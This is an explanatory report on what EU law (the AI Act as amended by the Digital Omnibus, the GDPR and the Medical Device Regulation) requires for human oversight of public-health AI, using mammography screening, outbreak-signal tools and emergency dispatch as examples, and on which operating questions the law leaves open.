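# Human oversight of AI in public health: what EU rules require and what they leave unspecified

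## What does human oversight of AI mean in public health?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system in use, question its outputs, and can override or stop it. Overriding an output means disregarding, changing or reversing it. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, requires oversight of "high-risk" systems, the categories subject to its main safety requirements. The stated aim, quoted from Article 14 in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), is to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights".

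Public-health AI is AI used to protect or improve the health of a population. Its uses include reading screening images, monitoring for outbreaks, sorting emergency calls and helping officials plan services. *Transforming Public Health Practice with Artificial Intelligence* (Oleribe, Uzoaru and colleagues, 2026) also describes chatbots that American health departments used to answer questions about testing and vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic, and weekly bulletins that South Korea's disease-control agency generated with AI from its flu and COVID-19 tracking.

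Definitions of oversight share a core but differ in what they add. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as at least one person actively monitoring a system's operation, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. The EDPS concentrates on the period when a system is running, because a person can then still step in before an output does harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds two conditions. First, an organisation must deliberately give particular people the role and train them for it, so a doctor who happens to spot a mistake does not count as overseeing the system. Second, oversight is judged by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. People can achieve this by taking over when the system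 fails, by detecting its errors or, hardest of all, by working with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. The natural measure of error detection is the catch rate, the share of a system's errors that the overseer detects and corrects.

### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, no output takes effect until a person has acted on it. With a human on the loop, the system runs by default while a person monitors it and can intervene. For example, an AI system might draft a warning to hospitals about a cluster of infections. If a duty officer has to press "send", the officer is in the loop. If the warning goes out after ten minutes unless the officer cancels it, the officer is on the loop.

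People use both labels loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that "human in the loop" can refer to someone who labels training examples for a learning system, or to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose classifying human roles by whether the process would still produce an output without the person. If it would not, the role is constitutive. If it would, and the person could only have blocked or changed the output, the role is corrective. Even a routine signature is constitutive when the output cannot take effect without it. A right of veto is corrective, although an older scale of automation levels places it just one step from an approval requirement.

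Baum and Laux argue that oversight belongs on the loop. They define an overseer as someone who has systematic preparation for the task and a position from which to consciously monitor the system and intervene, so as to reduce AI-induced risks substantially. Making someone a compulsory step in the process does not provide that preparation or position. A clerk who must click "approve" on every output, and does so without judging it, is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. The EDPS reaches much the same view by considering automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated output even when other evidence contradicts it. When an operator accepts an output mainly because the system produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person signs it.

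Baum and Laux's proposal about how to use these words is limited, since they do not set out to interpret the AI Act's own terms and chose not to survey rival usages. Their claim is compatible with hospital practice, where the doctor who uses an AI tool is often the only person placed to check it, because roles attach to functions and one person can hold two. Gaube and colleagues, who include Baum and Laux, count a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report as carrying out real-time oversight. The radiologist has to make the diagnosis, since nobody else will, and she can also reject the AI's contribution to it. Baum and Laux treat this double role as a risk that the design of the process should address, because someone busy running a process loses some of the distance they need to judge it. They suggest a further layer of review by someone independent, or software that shows operators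 where their judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

Oversight can also happen at different times. A person who can stop an output before it takes effect exercises what Baum and Laux call synchronous correction. Someone who reviews the logs every week works asynchronously and can improve only later outputs. A person may also set limits in advance and revise them with experience, which they call anticipatory oversight. Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction between layers of an organisation. In addition to real-time work on single outputs, they describe systemic oversight, in which for example a developer watches for drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change), and compliance oversight, in which an officer enforces legal and contractual duties.

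### Provider, deployer and overseer

Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in CT scans of the head. The company that developed the tool and sells it under its own name is the provider. The hospital, which uses the tool under its own authority, is the deployer. A senior radiologist whom the hospital appoints to audit the diagnoses is an overseer. The emergency doctors who read scans with the tool are its users, and they become overseers only if the hospital also assigns them oversight.

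*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* explains that the AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer to assign oversight to a person with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not regulate that person directly. A radiologist in this role, for example, is responsible for the oversight but depends on a product that one organisation built and another installed, with instructions she cannot independently verify. She therefore needs authority that she can use in practice. *The contractual vacuum*, an analysis of how public bodies buy AI, argues that a reviewer who lacks the contractual rights or technical means to understand an output is not exercising oversight in any substantial sense.

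### Populations instead of patients

The hospital example involves an identifiable patient and a clinician who knows the case, both of which public health often lacks. Chassang, Béranger and Rial-Sebbag (2025), in *The Emergence of AI in Public Health Is Calling for Operational Ethics*, trace the difference to each field's purpose, who is affected and who decides. Clinical ethics concerns the needs of particular patients, and decisions often happen one on one. Public health deals with populations made up of very different groups. Its decisions involve policymakers, community leaders and the general public, are often made at the policy level, and may trade one person's interests against everyone else's. There is therefore often no treating clinician to point out that an output does not fit a particular person, and the people affected may never learn that an AI system was involved.

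Some harm is also visible only in aggregate. Oleribe and colleagues cite a model that US hospitals widely used to predict patients' health needs. It used healthcare costs as a proxy for health status, so it underestimated the needs of Black patients. Someone reviewing one patient's score would have had little reason to object, since the error lay in the difference between groups. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from web searches, considerably overestimated them, and Google eventually discontinued it. An overseer could have found that error only by comparing the total with an independent count. Overseers of public-health AI therefore need aggregate data on its outputs, as well as the power to correct individual ones.

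### Two examples: mammograms and outbreak signals

Breast-cancer screening is on the border between the fields, since a programme invites a whole population and then examines one woman at a time. The AI is a medical device. The Maltese agency MDIA describes algorithms that flag suspicious findings on a mammogram in seconds and carry the CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of Sweden's MASAI trial, which tested one way to use such software. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk; one radiologist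 read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44 per cent reduction in reading work. A radiologist still read every mammogram and was a gate for the decision to call a woman back for tests. The AI's score determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination, so a person supervising that step would be on the loop.

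Some public health AI flags outbreak signals, which are unverified patterns in health data or media reports that may indicate an outbreak. *Internal Procedure on Automated Monitoring of Social Media for Epidemic Intelligence* (Espinosa, 2026) describes how the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), the EU's infectious-disease agency, uses a tool named episomer. The tool collects public posts containing chosen keywords from the social network Bluesky, about 150,000 a month by ECDC's estimate. It uses machine learning to infer locations from the text and raises an alert when posts on a topic in one place exceed the number expected from previous days. A duty officer or another member of the epidemic-intelligence team then checks the alerts by hand against official sources or with ECDC's contacts. Such a tool is usually not a medical device because it does not inform any individual's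 diagnosis or treatment.

ECDC uses no episomer data directly in anything it issues, so its staff control what reaches the agency's reports. They have no such control over what the tool misses, because an outbreak that produces no alert gives the duty officer nothing to review. Searching more widely takes a great deal of time. Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues (2026), in *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework*, measured that workload at Germany's public-health agency, the Robert Koch Institute. Its officers screen news and other public reports through Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a system led by the World Health Organization (WHO) and used in more than 110 member states, according to Health Tech World's *WHO upgrades public health intelligence system* (2025). In two weeks of July 2023, the team reported 20 signals, 16 of them found with EIOS. The officers'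 usual selection of 56 sources gave them 1,138 articles to screen. A selection of over 1,000 sources would have given them 35,546, for a slight gain in sensitivity and speed. This workload helps explain why agencies want software to do the sifting. The EIOS newsletter reports that WHO's regional office for Africa has built an AI classifier that highlights likely alerts among irrelevant articles. If the classifier fails to highlight an article that matters, an analyst in a hurry may well skip it.

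In mammography, the equivalent of the unseen miss is the interval cancer, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the comparison group. That difference of about two women in 10,000 is too small for any radiologist to notice from her own cases. Even with 105,934 women, the trial could not settle whether AI lowers the rate, because the data are compatible with anything from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. The trial did establish that the AI arrangement was not worse by more than the 20 per cent margin its designers had set, but the word "cuts" in AusDoc's headline overstates that result.

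### The implementation gap

An implementation gap exists when a rule requires people to oversee a system but nobody has defined how. *Executive decision support for managing AI risk in public health* contains the sentence "Epidemiologists must review outbreak alerts." An institute that adopts this rule still has to decide which alerts they must review, how quickly, and with what information on the screen. It also has to decide what an officer should do at three in the morning when official sources have reported nothing, and how the institute will learn of outbreaks that never produced an alert.

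Gaube and colleagues write that what oversight should entail is "typically unspecified". The EDPS warns that rules based on overly simple assumptions about oversight may leave obligations "unclear or insufficiently detailed". The problem existed before the AI Act. In *Implementation Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence Translation Into Health Care Practice*, Gama, Tyskbo and colleagues (2022) searched the literature up to March 2020 for frameworks that could guide the introduction of AI into health care. Seven articles qualified, and only two contained formal frameworks that directly addressed this introduction. They also found that the established framework for new health technologies omitted human oversight, among other topics. A more recent compliance guide for healthcare facilities, *The EU AI Act*, interprets the oversight duty as calling for a multidisciplinary committee of a kind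 that most facilities lack.

EU product law often leaves such detail to harmonised standards, which are European technical standards. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited a standard, those who follow it are presumed to comply. For certain products, including many medical devices, a designated organisation called a notified body then assesses whether the product meets the requirements. Until someone supplies the detail, a deployer can comply in good faith without knowing how well its oversight works. For example, a screening programme may appoint a competent radiologist, train her and give her the authority to override the software, yet not know what share of the software's errors she catches.

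ECDC's procedure for its own tool specifies some of what EU rules leave open. It names the staff who review alerts, puts two experts on the duty team, and requires them to confirm information from social media with other sources. It sets no deadline for the review and lists no record that reviewers must keep.

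## What do the EU rules require, and what do they leave open?

Five articles of the AI Act concern human oversight. Article 14 sets out the core duty. Article 13 covers the instructions that come with a system, and Article 26 covers the organisation that uses it (the deployer). Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out an assessment before they use a system, and Article 4 deals with what staff know about AI. Two older laws overlap with these articles. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over automated decisions about them, and the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017 covers software with a medical purpose.

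Most of the AI Act's oversight duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. It was published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometrics, employment and access to essential services. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices such as mammogram-reading software.

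### Article 14: what a system must let people do

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the wording as consolidated on 27 July 2026, which the Omnibus left unchanged. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, with suitable interface tools, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The Act does not define "effectively". Because the duty concerns what the product makes possible, a mammography tool with a clear display and a working off switch could satisfy it even if clinic staff ignored both.

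Paragraph 2 sets the aim of preventing or minimising risks, especially those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The aim also covers risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines this as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour. For instance, a screening centre might run the software on images from a type of scanner that the provider had excluded. Paragraph 2 doesn't quantify "minimise", so a deployer cannot work out from it how many uncaught errors would be too many.

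Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In breast screening, the provider might design the software to hide its marks until the radiologist has recorded her own reading, or it might specify that the hospital, as deployer, have two radiologists read every high-scoring examination. The provider chooses these measures before the product goes on sale, when it doesn't yet know how many radiologists a given hospital employs.

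Paragraph 4 lists five abilities. The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system informs a decision that a person takes;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
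- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

Being able to interpret and override a system's output helps a radiologist reviewing a marked mammogram, but is of little use when a system misses an outbreak and generates no alert. Monitoring for unexpected performance could reveal the miss, but only if the overseer has other data to compare with the system's output, such as laboratory-confirmed cases. Article 14 does not require anyone to provide such data.

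The text's only requirement on automation bias is that the system enable overseers to remain aware of it. A radiologist may know that people over-rely on software and still over-rely on it herself.

The stop button is meant to bring the software to a "safe state", but a screening programme also has to keep its service running. If the software had cut a programme's reading work by 44 per cent, as in the MASAI trial, switching it off and returning to two readers for every examination would increase that work by almost 80 per cent. Article 14 does not require anyone to keep the extra readers available.

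Paragraph 5 is the only part of the article that specifies how many people must be involved in oversight. It applies to remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. A deployer may not act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Neither mammography software nor an outbreak tool identifies people in this way, so the Act does not require two overseers for either. The paragraph does show that legislators could set a minimum number and require independent checks when they wanted to.

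### The provider's instructions and the deployer's staff

Deployers learn from the instructions for use which oversight measures the provider has left to them. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires these instructions to describe the oversight measures, including technical features that help deployers interpret the output. The instructions must also state how accurate the system was in testing, what could reduce that accuracy, and any known circumstances that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they must report performance for particular groups of people.

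Deployers can use these accuracy figures to estimate how many errors their staff will need to catch. If the instructions for a mammography tool state that it misses one cancer in ten, a programme that expects 600 cancers among the women it screens can expect the tool to miss about 60, which its radiologists would have to find without the software's help. The programme also needs to know how many of those 60 its radiologists will find, which the tool's accuracy figure does not show. Article 13 does not require the provider to report how often overseers detected the system's errors in testing, how long a proper review takes or how many outputs one person can review in a shift.

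The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It specifies no profession, qualification, length of training or seniority, and "support" could mean anything from a colleague on call to protected time.

Paragraph 3 of the same article expressly preserves "the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities" in implementing the oversight measures that the provider indicated. This leaves staffing to the deployer, so a hospital can decide who carries out each measure, how many people share the work and on what rota. It cannot skip an oversight measure that the instructions include, because paragraph 1 requires it to follow them, and its duties under other EU and national laws still apply.

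Together, the three articles make the deployer's duty about as detailed as the provider's instructions. The provider identifies the oversight measures and includes them in the instructions, and the deployer implements them. If the instructions for a mammography tool state only that a qualified radiologist should review the output, a hospital can comply by assigning the review to a qualified radiologist with suitable training, authority and support, without having to check whether she has enough time to do it.

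Article 26 also comes closest in the Act to a rule on when to stop using a system. Deployers must monitor the system on the basis of its instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, they must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority. They must also immediately report serious incidents, which include malfunctions that lead, even indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health.

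Deciding how many errors amount to such a reason requires judgement. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) applies the rules to software that sorts prostate MRI scans. It interprets any missed or delayed diagnosis of a significant cancer as an incident, and says a hospital should report a cluster of missed cancers as a suspected serious incident. That is a sensible working rule, but the Act does not state how many cases make a cluster. The judgement is harder in breast screening, which misses some cancers with or without AI, so one interval cancer is weak evidence that the software has become unsafe.

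Article 26 requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs, to the extent that they control them, for a period appropriate to its intended purpose and for at least six months. Six months is short for screening, because an interval cancer may be found as much as two years later, and a programme that kept logs for only six months would by then have deleted the record of what the software did. The words "appropriate to the intended purpose" arguably require a longer period here, but each programme has to reach that conclusion itself. The requirement covers only logs that the system generates, and Article 26 does not require an overseer to record that she overrode an output, or why.

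### Who has to describe their oversight in advance

Some deployers must put their arrangements in writing before they first use a system. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of certain systems used in banking and insurance. *Recital 96*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists healthcare among public services, so the duty also covers privately run hospitals.

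The assessment must describe how the deployer will implement the oversight measures, following the instructions for use. It must also cover how long and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, and what happens if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer notifies the market surveillance authority of the results and updates the information when it considers that something has changed. Under the Omnibus, the deployer can reuse relevant parts of an existing data protection impact assessment, and the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for the Act, is to develop a template that makes this easier.

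AI that is high-risk only because it is a medical device falls outside Article 27. The article covers the uses in Annex III, whereas medical devices are classed as high-risk under separate rules for regulated products. A public screening programme therefore does not have to describe its oversight of mammogram-reading software in an Article 27 assessment. It must still comply with Article 26 once that article applies, but no authority will automatically receive an account of how it does so. If a device also serves an Annex III use, the exclusion does not seem to apply.

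*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum standard, so member states can scrutinise public-sector AI more rigorously before it is used, but that providers' duties are the same throughout the EU. If that is right, a health ministry could ask its agencies to state in the assessment how many reviewers there will be and what procedures they will follow, but it could not add its own design requirements for the products.

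### What staff need to know now

Article 4 already applies to every AI system used professionally, whatever its risk category. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. Since July 2026, the amended article has instead required them to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Commission wanted to remove the duty on organisations altogether, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping it in this softer form.

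The change matters to overseers mainly before Article 26 applies. From August 2028, that article will require a hospital that uses newly launched mammography software to assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence and training. Until then, the AI Act requires only that the hospital take some measures to support its staff's knowledge of AI, and a short online course might be enough.

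### Human intervention under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a controller (the organisation responsible for the data) relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Decisions based on health data also require either explicit consent or a substantial public interest grounded in law, together with suitable safeguards. The Omnibus states that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR.

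Many AI systems used in health fall outside Article 22 because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. In the MASAI trial, radiologists decided which women to recall, so Article 22 could cover those decisions only if the radiologists merely deferred to the software. The European Data Protection Supervisor regards such deference as automation in effect. The software's score alone determined whether one or two radiologists read an examination. It is debatable whether this affects a woman significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, because it changes her chance of a correct result without directly deciding anything about her.

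An outbreak alert about a town is not a decision about an identifiable person, so the town's residents cannot invoke Article 22. Article 22 also does not specify how an organisation should provide human intervention, including what the person who intervenes must know and how quickly she must respond. It works case by case, so someone has to know about an automated decision and object to it. It does not make anyone responsible for checking how well the system performs across a population.

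### What the Medical Device Regulation lacks

Until August 2028, the main EU law on the safety of a mammography tool is the MDR, which has no specific requirement for human oversight. Shojaei and colleagues compared the duties that the MDR and the AI Act impose after a product's launch, sorting them into ten groups. Oversight was one of the two groups where the duties were most concentrated in the AI Act. The closest MDR provision they found, section 17(1) of Annex I, calls for safety mechanisms that could imply the ability to override a device, but it does not define anyone's oversight duties.

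In other respects the MDR goes further than the AI Act. It requires manufacturers to report statistically significant increases in non-serious incidents, which the AI Act does not, and to compile periodic safety reports. Such reports could reveal a slow decline in a mammography tool's accuracy, but the manufacturer is responsible for them and depends on what hospitals tell it. The MDR does not require hospitals to appoint someone to question the device's output.

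The AI Act fills part of that gap, but Shojaei and colleagues consider its meaning of oversight a central ambiguity. Oversight of a diagnostic tool could mean verifying its outputs, for example by confirming each lesion it detects, or making sure the whole system works properly, for example by reviewing its logs. The choice greatly affects staffing. In their prostate example, the software's output is the final diagnosis for the scans it is most confident are negative, and radiologists read the rest. If oversight meant expert review of every output, the software would save no work. Shojaei and colleagues based this on legal analysis and did not test any of it in a clinic. They call on regulators to define minimum oversight actions, thresholds for escalating a case, expected documentation and the division of duties between manufacturer and hospital.

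### The delay and the dispute over medical devices

The Omnibus delayed the oversight duties by sixteen months for Annex III uses and by a year for products. According to its preamble, this was because the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. Cuatrecasas explains that the European Commission had proposed starting the duties a set period after it confirmed that the standards and other compliance tools were available. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, preferred fixed dates. The duties will therefore begin on schedule even if the standards and other tools are still not available.

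Providers and deployers of a system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply are exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of the same model, including those sold later, as long as one was on the market in time. For example, if a private clinic bought a mammography tool in 2029 that first went on sale in 2027, and the design stayed the same, neither the clinic nor the provider would have to meet the duties in Articles 14 and 26. Software that its provider revises often may lose the exemption quickly. Systems intended for use by public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, but the amended article does not specify whether a hospital run by a regional health service counts as a public authority.

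One dispute in the negotiations was whether medical devices should be under these rules at all. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, says it wanted the requirements for medical AI implemented through the MDR and its sister regulation on laboratory tests, arguing that these already impose rigorous safety and performance requirements. In its view, a parallel set of duties adds complexity and paperwork without raising the standard, and may delay patients' access to new technology. Parliament supported that approach, but the Council's position prevailed and medical devices remain under both regimes.

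The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME) and the European Hospital and Healthcare Federation (HOPE), two bodies on the users' side, argued the opposite in an open letter that the Dutch publication ICT&health reported on in March 2026. They wrote that the device rules were made for traditional, predictable products and hardly address biased algorithms, unrepresentative data or a model whose performance deteriorates. They expected notified bodies and member states to develop differing interpretations if medical AI left the Act. They also disputed that the Act would create a second bureaucracy, since the same notified bodies could check its requirements as part of the existing device assessment.

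The comparison by Shojaei and colleagues partly supports each side. The two laws overlap broadly on planning for safety monitoring and on investigating incidents, so MedTech Europe's complaint about duplication is plausible there. They overlap very little on human oversight. HOPE argued for keeping rules that place duties on hospitals themselves. However, MedTech Europe did not ask legislators to abolish oversight, and a single set of device rules could serve patients just as well if it included an equivalent duty for hospitals.

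A compromise in the Omnibus may still reduce the overlap. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where it can limit the AI Act's requirements for regulated products because product law already protects people at least as well. It may limit Articles 13 and 14, among others, but not Article 26. Because the MDR contains so little on oversight, the Commission would struggle to show that the device rules already match Article 14.

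That could change if legislators rewrite the device rules. The European Commission proposed a revision in December 2025 (COM(2025) 1023). According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, it would make those rules the primary framework for medical AI, and the AI Act would apply only to a limited extent. Parliament and the Council had not adopted the revision by mid-2026. MedTech Europe calls it the "critical vehicle" for obtaining what the group failed to get in the Omnibus.

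The Omnibus moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime, and the European Commission must now write the relevant AI requirements into the machinery rules. The list of what it must carry over, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, includes the design requirements, among them Article 14, and several duties of providers, but not Article 26. If legislators did the same for medical devices, mammography software would still need an override, but hospitals might no longer have to assign a competent person to use it.

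### Which operating questions have an answer?

A screening programme or public-health institute setting up oversight has to settle at least eight practical questions. The table shows what the AI Act as amended, the GDPR and the MDR require on each question, including duties that do not apply yet. A provider's instructions may settle some of the questions for a particular product, and national law or professional rules may settle others.

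| Operating question | Does EU law answer it? | What the law provides |
|---|---|---|
| Who oversees the system? | Partly | People with the "necessary" competence, training, authority and support; no named profession, qualification or degree of independence |
| How many people? | Silent | A minimum of two, but only for remote biometric identification |
| How much time per case? | Silent | No minimum time per case and no limit on cases per shift |
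| Which cases do they review? | Silent | Measures must be in proportion to the risk; no rule on whether to review every output, a sample or only uncertain ones |
| What triggers a stop? | Partly | Deployers must suspend use if they have reason to consider that it may present a risk; no error rate or number of incidents |
| What replaces the system? | Silent | Overseers must be able to halt the system in a safe state; no duty to keep staff or a manual procedure ready |
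| What do people record? | Partly | Deployers keep automatic logs for at least six months, and some describe their oversight in advance; no general duty to record overrides or the reasons for them |
| What catch rate is sufficient? | Silent | Providers must state the system's accuracy; no target for overseers and no duty to measure how many errors they catch |

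## Which public-health systems does the oversight duty cover?

The oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act apply only to high-risk systems, so an organisation has to classify a system before it knows whether they apply. Under Article 6, the high-risk category covers products that an independent body must assess before they go on sale, such as many medical devices, and the uses in Annex III, a closed list covering eight areas from education to border control. Classification under Article 6 does not depend on how many people a system affects, and several systems that monitor whole populations fall outside the high-risk category.

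The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give worked examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not. The Commission issued them on 19 May and, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*, extended the consultation by a month to 23 July. The guidelines were still a draft when the consultation closed, so classifications that rely on them are provisional. Even a final version would give only the Commission's interpretation of the Act.

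### The route for medical devices

The first route covers an AI system that is a product under one of the safety laws in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product, if the product needs a third-party assessment. The Medical Device Regulation is one of those laws, and its third party is a notified body. Software that a company sells separately, with its own intended purpose, is the product. If the company builds it into a scanner, it may be a safety component, a term that includes any part whose failure endangers health. The European Commission counts false negatives and false positives as possible failures, so a component that reads images could well qualify.

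Manufacturers can certify most devices in class I, the lowest-risk class, without a notified body. Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, where a notified body is required. The AI Act uses this ranking and has no separate test of how dangerous a device is.

### The entries in Annex III

Three entries matter most for public health. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use, or others use on their behalf, to assess whether people qualify for essential public benefits and services, healthcare among them. It also covers systems used to grant, reduce or withdraw those benefits and services. The European Commission interprets the entry to include software that allocates limited hours of home care among people who already qualify. By the same reasoning, a system that a health authority used to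 rank residents for a scarce vaccine would probably be high-risk. So would a European counterpart of the American model that underestimated Black patients' needs, if a public authority used its scores to decide who received extra care.

Point 5(d) covers systems that "evaluate and classify emergency calls by natural persons" and systems that dispatch ambulances and other first responders or decide which calls they answer first. It also mentions "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", but the grammar is awkward, and in one passage the European Commission takes it to mean AI that dispatches triage systems, which makes little sense. In the Commission's clearer examples, software that prioritises patients in an emergency department is high-risk even if it makes no clinical assessment. If it does make one, it may be a medical device, in which case the provider has to check the product route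 first.

Point 7(b), on migration and border control, covers systems that competent authorities use to assess whether someone who wants to enter or has entered a member state might threaten security, migrate irregularly or pose "a health risk".

### Why adding a person does not change the category

A provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk category by having a person make the final decision. The European Commission reasons that classification depends on the system's purpose, which human involvement does not change. One of its examples is software that assesses applications for healthcare to determine whether an outside body should examine them in depth. The software is high-risk even though a case handler decides whether to forward each application.

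Article 6(3) does exempt some Annex III systems. The law-firm blog Data Protection Report (2026) sets out the four conditions, at least one of which a system must meet:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
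- it prepares for an assessment that falls under Annex III.

The provider judges whether a condition for the exemption applies, documents its reasoning and registers the system in an EU database. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate or predict something about them.

Human review can help a provider show that it meets one of these conditions. The European Commission would exempt software that summarises medical reports for a case handler who decides on healthcare benefits, partly because the handler must review the relevant information first. But Article 26 does not apply to an exempt system, so the authority has no duty under that article to make sure the handler is competent, trained or free to disagree, even though the exemption depends partly on the handler's review.

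### How six kinds of system would be classified

The table applies these rules to six uses of AI in public health. Each answer depends on the purpose the provider has specified, so two products with similar technology can belong in different rows.

| System | Likely status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mammogram reading | High-risk | Medical device that needs a notified body |
| Emergency dispatch | High-risk | Annex III, point 5(d) |
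| Outbreak-signal detection | Outside the category | No matching entry |
| Epidemic forecasting | Usually outside | Point 5(d) applies only if the forecast helps decide when or where to send emergency services |
| Monitoring of health misinformation | Outside the category | No matching entry |
| Border testing | High-risk if it selects individuals | Annex III, point 7(b) |

### Mammograms and emergency calls

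Software that reads mammograms informs a diagnosis, which puts it in class IIa or above. It is almost certainly high-risk as long as medical devices remain under the AI Act's main regime.

A screening programme may also use AI earlier, to decide whom to invite. The European Commission classifies a system that suggests personalised invitations to screening, such as mammograms, as high-risk under point 5(a) if it also evaluates eligibility. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care falls outside point 5(a), provided that nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude people or otherwise influence their access. Many programmes would struggle to meet that condition. If appointments are limited and a programme first invites the women with the highest predicted risk, it is using the output to prioritise.

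The same programme could therefore have two high-risk systems with different duties. Oversight duties would start in December 2027 for the invitation software and in August 2028 for the image reader. If the programme is publicly run, it would have to describe in an Article 27 assessment how it oversees the invitation software, but not how it oversees the image reader, whose errors can leave a cancer undetected.

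Emergency dispatch is the clearest Annex III case. The Commission's examples include software that assigns an urgency level to calls to 112, the European emergency number. They also include an assistant that listens to calls for signs of a life-threatening emergency and alerts the call-taker. The assistant is high-risk because it helps classify the call, even though the call-taker makes the decision.

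A tool that transcribes poor-quality calls and picks out relevant keywords is outside the entry because, in the Commission's view, it does not evaluate or classify the call. The difference between the two tools may be small in practice. If the transcription tool displayed "not breathing" in red, a call-taker would probably treat that as an assessment of urgency. The Commission does not discuss such displays, so the provider would have to decide whether its tool was classifying calls.

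### Outbreak signals, forecasts and misinformation

Outbreak-signal detection is probably outside the category. A tool like ECDC's episomer, which looks for unusual numbers of social-media posts about a disease, does not inform anyone's diagnosis or evaluate anyone's eligibility for a service. The closest Annex III entry is point 5(d), because an outbreak may need an emergency response. The European Commission excludes from that entry systems that look for early signs of disasters but do not decide when or where to send emergency services. One of its examples is software that processes "social media feeds to detect when a new topic is trending", which is close to what episomer does. The examples concern floods, wildfires and earthquakes, not disease, but the same reasoning applies to outbreaks.

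The classification could change if an institute connected its tool to another system. When several AI systems together influence a decision about an individual, the Commission treats them as one system. Its example is software that calculates risk levels for groups of travellers, combined with a simple rule-based program that applies those levels to named people. Neither part is high-risk alone, but together they are. An outbreak tool could become part of a high-risk system in the same way if it supplied a list of affected regions to a border system that then flagged travellers from those regions.

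Data Protection Report points out that an organisation can also take on a provider's duties without developing anything, if it uses a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose. For example, a regional ambulance service that set up a general-purpose chatbot to sort emergency calls would become the provider of a high-risk system.

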